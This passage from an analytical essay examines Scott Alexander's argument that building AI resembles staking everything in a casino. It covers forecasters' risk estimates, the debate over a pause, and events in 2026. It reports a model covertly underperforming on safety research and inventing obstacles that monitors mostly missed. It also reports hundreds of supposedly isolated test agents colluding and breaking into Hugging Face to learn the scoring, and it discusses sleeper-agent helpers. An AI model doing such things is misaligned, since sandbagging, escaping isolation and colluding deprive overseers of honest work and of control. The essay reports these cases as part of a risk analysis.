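Clancy estimated the actual yearly danger from a forecasting tournament in which 170 participants debated long-run risks to humanity. Half were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and half were experts in the subjects. His estimates run from 0.002%, based on the superforecasters, to 0.04%, based on the experts. Even the higher figure is only a third of his limit. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

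The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The experts put the yearly risk of extinction at 140 times the superforecasters' estimate. If the experts are right, then in one version of the model faster science is a bad bet for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of today's welfare. If the superforecasters are right, it is a bad bet only for people who value the future vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction, and only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity.

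Clancy's results support Alexander's distinction without relying on Kelly's rule. The harm from pandemics that civilization could survive doesn't outweigh the benefits of science at the rates either group of forecasters expects, but a small risk of extinction can.

### Faults that stay hidden

Before introducing his casino analogy, Alexander also argued that AI should be treated as an exception because a faulty AI might seem to work well. This was mostly speculation in 2023, but there is now some evidence for parts of it.

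In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A new model can therefore develop a fault that the usual checks don't catch, although staff did notice this one. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which is different from waiting for a chance to do as much damage as possible.

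In the other case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This supports part of Alexander's worry about millions of copies with the same fault, since hundreds of agents misbehaved together in a way their developer had not intended. But the first case involved poor research and the second a computer break-in, so neither shows that AI systems can end civilization.

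## Estimates of the odds and the debate over a pause

None of these incidents gives a probability that AI will end civilization, and Alexander's argument depends on one. A commenter on his essay argued that someone who thinks the odds of a killer AI are 50-50 should oppose AI research, but that someone who puts them at one in a million, and thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance of destroying civilization within a century, should ignore the killer AI when deciding what to do.

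### The estimates of March 2023

Six days after the essay, Alexander published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which listed various people's estimates of the odds of disaster. The last column below applies each estimate to the essay's closing example of ten technologies like AI.

| Who | Estimated risk from AI | Chance of surviving ten such gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | 82% |
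| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% | 74% |
| Median machine learning researcher, in a survey led by Katja Grace | 5–10% | 35–60% |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 10–20% | 11–35% |
| Average person working on AI alignment | about 30% | 3% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% | 1% |
| Holden Karnofsky, philanthropic funder | 50% | 0.1% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | over 90% | below 1 in 10 billion |

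Alexander's own figure gives humanity about one chance in 55 of surviving, instead of one in 1,024, so extinction is still almost certain. The lowest estimates make survival likely, so the essay's closing example mostly persuades people who already think the risk is high.

Alexander took these figures from people who worry about AI, so his list leaves out many lower estimates. In the forecasting tournament that Clancy used, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

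The people on the list were answering somewhat different questions. Some readers had taken Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never called it one and that his estimate depended on how the question was worded. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from any cause, well above 2%, and he expected AI to be involved somehow, because it would soon be involved in everything. He gave a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

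Wording affects survey answers too. Some of Grace's respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. A larger survey in late 2023 found the same two medians.

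### How people arrive at such numbers

Alexander's 33% estimate depends on which of two kinds of AI becomes capable enough first. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to invent its weapons in secret while people tried to stop it. An AI helping people prevent this would have all the data, computing power and human cooperation it needed. Alexander therefore expects the helpful kind to become good enough at its job first. Millions of copies of such an AI, each as capable as Einstein, might work out how to align their more powerful successors.

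The pessimistic case is that some of these helpers are sleeper agents, which have other goals and behave well until they can pursue them. They would give their developers a convincing but wrong solution, and the next generation would have the same fault. Alexander thought the outcome depended partly on how intelligent an AI must be before it relentlessly pursues a single goal, and partly on whether people can check a solution they could not have found themselves. He was fairly optimistic about both, but he did not calculate his 33% estimate from them. He admitted going "back and forth more than I can really justify."

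A calculation would not necessarily be more reliable. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, considers ten arguments against AI doom, each with a 20% chance of being right. If disaster is avoided when any one of them is right, the chance of disaster is the chance that all ten are wrong, which is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. But if each argument has a 10% chance of being right, the result is 35%, and if each has a 30% chance, it is 3%. These results cover almost the whole range from Alexander's estimate to Aaronson's. Hanania gives 25% to one of his own arguments, that extra intelligence soon stops being much of an advantage, but says he made the figure up. Nobody has the evidence to tell 10% from 30% for a claim like that. The calculation also assumes that the arguments are independent, but several could fail because of the same mistake.

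By June 2026, when he published *My AI Opinions*, Alexander had lowered his estimate to 20%. He thought it would be 50% if companies put only as much effort into safety as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. He was hopeful because language models seemed friendly and already understood human values, though he said he might be optimistic because he did not understand the technical problems well enough. He also admitted he might be attached to 20% because it "doesn't sound too high or too low".

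The 20% covers only AIs that would want to eliminate humanity. If that doesn't happen, Alexander sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, such as through a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Together these come to about 44%, which is his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe as Aaronson and others use the term.

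Nobody can score these estimates like a weather forecaster's, because extinction happens at most once. They still help show what people disagree about. For example, at a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, Jones's planner would build AI on Aaronson's estimate but not on Alexander's, even with the same values.

### The calls for a pause

Alexander proposed no policy in his essay, but others soon did. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, to be imposed by governments if the companies would not agree. More than a thousand people had signed by the end of the month, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

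A week later, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that this was far too little. He wanted large-scale training to stop until researchers had solved alignment, and he was willing to have governments bomb data centres to enforce the halt, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Alexander's argument fits Yudkowsky's demand better than it fits the letter's call for a six-month pause. If building the next system means staking everything, the pause only postpones the bet, unless researchers use the time to make the system safer.

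Aaronson replied on 30 March with a blog post arguing that anyone who wants to stop scaling AI should have a coherent reason. He asked the letter's signers whether they would also have paused the printing press, why they wanted six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He also asked how people who had ridiculed GPT as unimpressive could now call it an existential danger. He thought Yudkowsky could answer all of these questions consistently. In Yudkowsky's view, AI differs from the printing press because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and training can resume when researchers can explain mathematically why a system will do no harm.

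But Aaronson still saw too many gaps in the story of how a new training run would kill everyone. He could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world. He said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough for him to support a pause. That condition is sensible if small disasters come before large ones, but if the first disaster could end civilization, waiting for it means taking the kind of risk that Alexander argues against.

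Cowen, the economist who had offered Bankman-Fried the double-or-nothing game, argued for going ahead with AI. He pointed out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would follow, and thought nobody could foresee the effects of AI either. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other specific future. He also warned that people who keep arguing about the future tend to become pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working.

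In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution), Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander argued that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would know what to expect, and that would not be reassuring. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which was to kill everybody, but this would not make the risk 1%, because the list could be made longer or shorter at will.

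Past cases do not settle the matter either, because people can choose which ones to count. Alexander suggests that about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have killed nobody off, which makes the base rate zero. But he also says that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human ancestor and wiped it out, which makes the rate 100%. (The second claim is too strong, since some of those ancestors may simply have evolved into their successors.)

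Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason for confidence. But he also says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which has the same weakness as the list of alien motives. "AI kills everyone" can be one possibility out of two or one out of a hundred, depending on how someone divides up the future. Total ignorance therefore justifies neither the 50-50 odds in the casino essay nor Cowen's confidence. Alexander also never really answered Cowen's point that disasters are easier to imagine. That point is a good reason to distrust a vivid scenario, though not to ignore it.

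By October 2023 Alexander was distinguishing several proposals called a pause, ranging from a fixed delay like the letter's to a complete stop. The most strategic was the "surgical pause". If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, a pause of just under two years would give safety researchers as much time as possible without losing the West's lead. But people may not know when dangerous AI is about to arrive, or how large the lead is.

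### Rivals and enforcement

Few published replies addressed Alexander's casino argument. Most of the response came in the essay's comment section, where the practical objections were often about other people's choices. One commenter wrote that a gambler can leave the casino, but somebody else might still invent a dangerous AI. In the analogy, any player can stake everyone's money. This makes refusing to bet less safe than Alexander suggests, but it doesn't improve the odds of the bet.

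Commenters on Aaronson's post made a similar objection to the open letter. One said that an American moratorium would give China a six-month head start. Another, Henry Kautz, predicted that a government ban would last longer than six months and extend beyond language models, and that research in the United States and Europe would lose its funding for years.

Even people who would like to slow down cite this problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that slowing the technology would probably be good if it could be done elegantly, but that no coordinated global slowdown exists. The objection is strongest against one country stopping alone. Under the pause Alexander supported in 2026, the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres and limit training to an agreed rate, so that researchers could test each generation of AI thoroughly. He estimated a 15% chance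 that negotiations would produce a good agreement if the United States started them immediately. He put the chance of a good agreement before AI became too powerful to stop at 40%, partly because an AI disaster might frighten both governments into it.

A global agreement needs enforcement. One commenter on the casino essay cited India's 1974 nuclear test as the kind of surprise every government would fear from its rivals. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose argued against even a pause that worked, because the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe.

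That danger grows the longer a pause lasts. As long as training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres, inspectors can watch a small number of sites without a world government. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller groups can do the same work, and inspectors have to watch many more people. For this reason, Alexander preferred a slowdown to a complete stop, though he thought a good agreement could still gain 20 to 50 years.

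### The risks of waiting

Another objection was that AI might protect humanity from other dangers, so not building it also carries risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more generally that stagnation is not safe once dangerous technologies exist. A society that stops at a level of technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. Faster progress may raise the yearly risk for a while but shorten the time a society spends in danger, especially since richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

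This is a good argument against stopping forever, but a much weaker one against a short pause. It works best for dangers that people live with year after year, such as nuclear arsenals. The danger in Alexander's bet instead comes from taking the step at all, so taking it sooner does not make it safer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the objection further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, not to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die anyway without some radical advance in medicine. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy young adult. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody,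 building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This result depends on counting only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about whether humanity has descendants would find it absurd to accept a 97% risk of extinction, and Alexander's argument is about losing the ability to continue. In addition, a patient can consent to surgery for himself, whereas a company that builds superintelligence imposes the risk on everybody.

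Bostrom's way of counting can still justify a pause. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay would deprive roughly that share of people of their chance of a much longer life. If the risk from AI is 20%, the delay is worth it for people now alive if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom often favours moving quickly until a system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

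Alexander made a rougher version of this comparison in 2026. For a 30-year pause, he guessed a 5% chance that humanity would destroy itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. He called these "fake numbers" and noted that together they were almost as high as his estimate of the risk from AI. He still thought a 30-year pause was probably worthwhile, and that pauses of around five years were "no-brainers".

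His numbers support the second judgement better than the first. If the risk is spread evenly over time, they imply a background risk of about 14% over thirty years but only 2.5% over five. He thought that a very good alignment team with years to work would lower the risk from AI by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. A five-year pause would therefore offset its background risk if it achieved an eighth of that improvement, while a thirty-year pause would need nearly three quarters of it. Alexander doubted that a pause would help alignment much, and expected it mainly to delay the dangerous moment.

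This argument differs in kind from the one in his 2023 essay, which treated building AI as staking everything and declining to build it as the safe choice. By 2026 Alexander was treating both choices as gambles with humanity's survival and asking which had the better odds. Kelly's rule cannot rank them, because it assigns both a value of minus infinity.

### The question in 2026

Alexander said he "nervously but committedly" supported activism for a pause. He worried that its strongest forms would turn activists against safety researchers or lead to a badly designed pause.

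Aaronson's views had changed more. In March, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he could hardly improve on the message of Daniel Roher's documentary about AI, that citizens should demand action from their governments because technology leaders were in a race they could not leave on their own. In September, after AI systems had solved a series of famous mathematical problems, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in their lifetimes, and that he had been wrong. This does not mean he now shares Yudkowsky's odds. He urged mathematicians to consider working on alignment, but did not call for a pause.

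The tragedy that might have changed Aaronson's mind in 2023 had not happened either. In August he noted that AIs were breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers, which people had once been ridiculed for predicting. So far the AIs had done this only to cheat on evaluations, and nobody had died. He hoped the world would take the warning seriously.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post written after the Hugging Face break-in, called a pause or slowdown "pretty likely". Its author had supported a pause but had become more wary of one.

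Companies have held back individual models without stopping development. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

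Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, though none is law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by Transformer (December 2026). The closest to a slowdown is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. Alexander mostly follows the timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the group wrote that without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.
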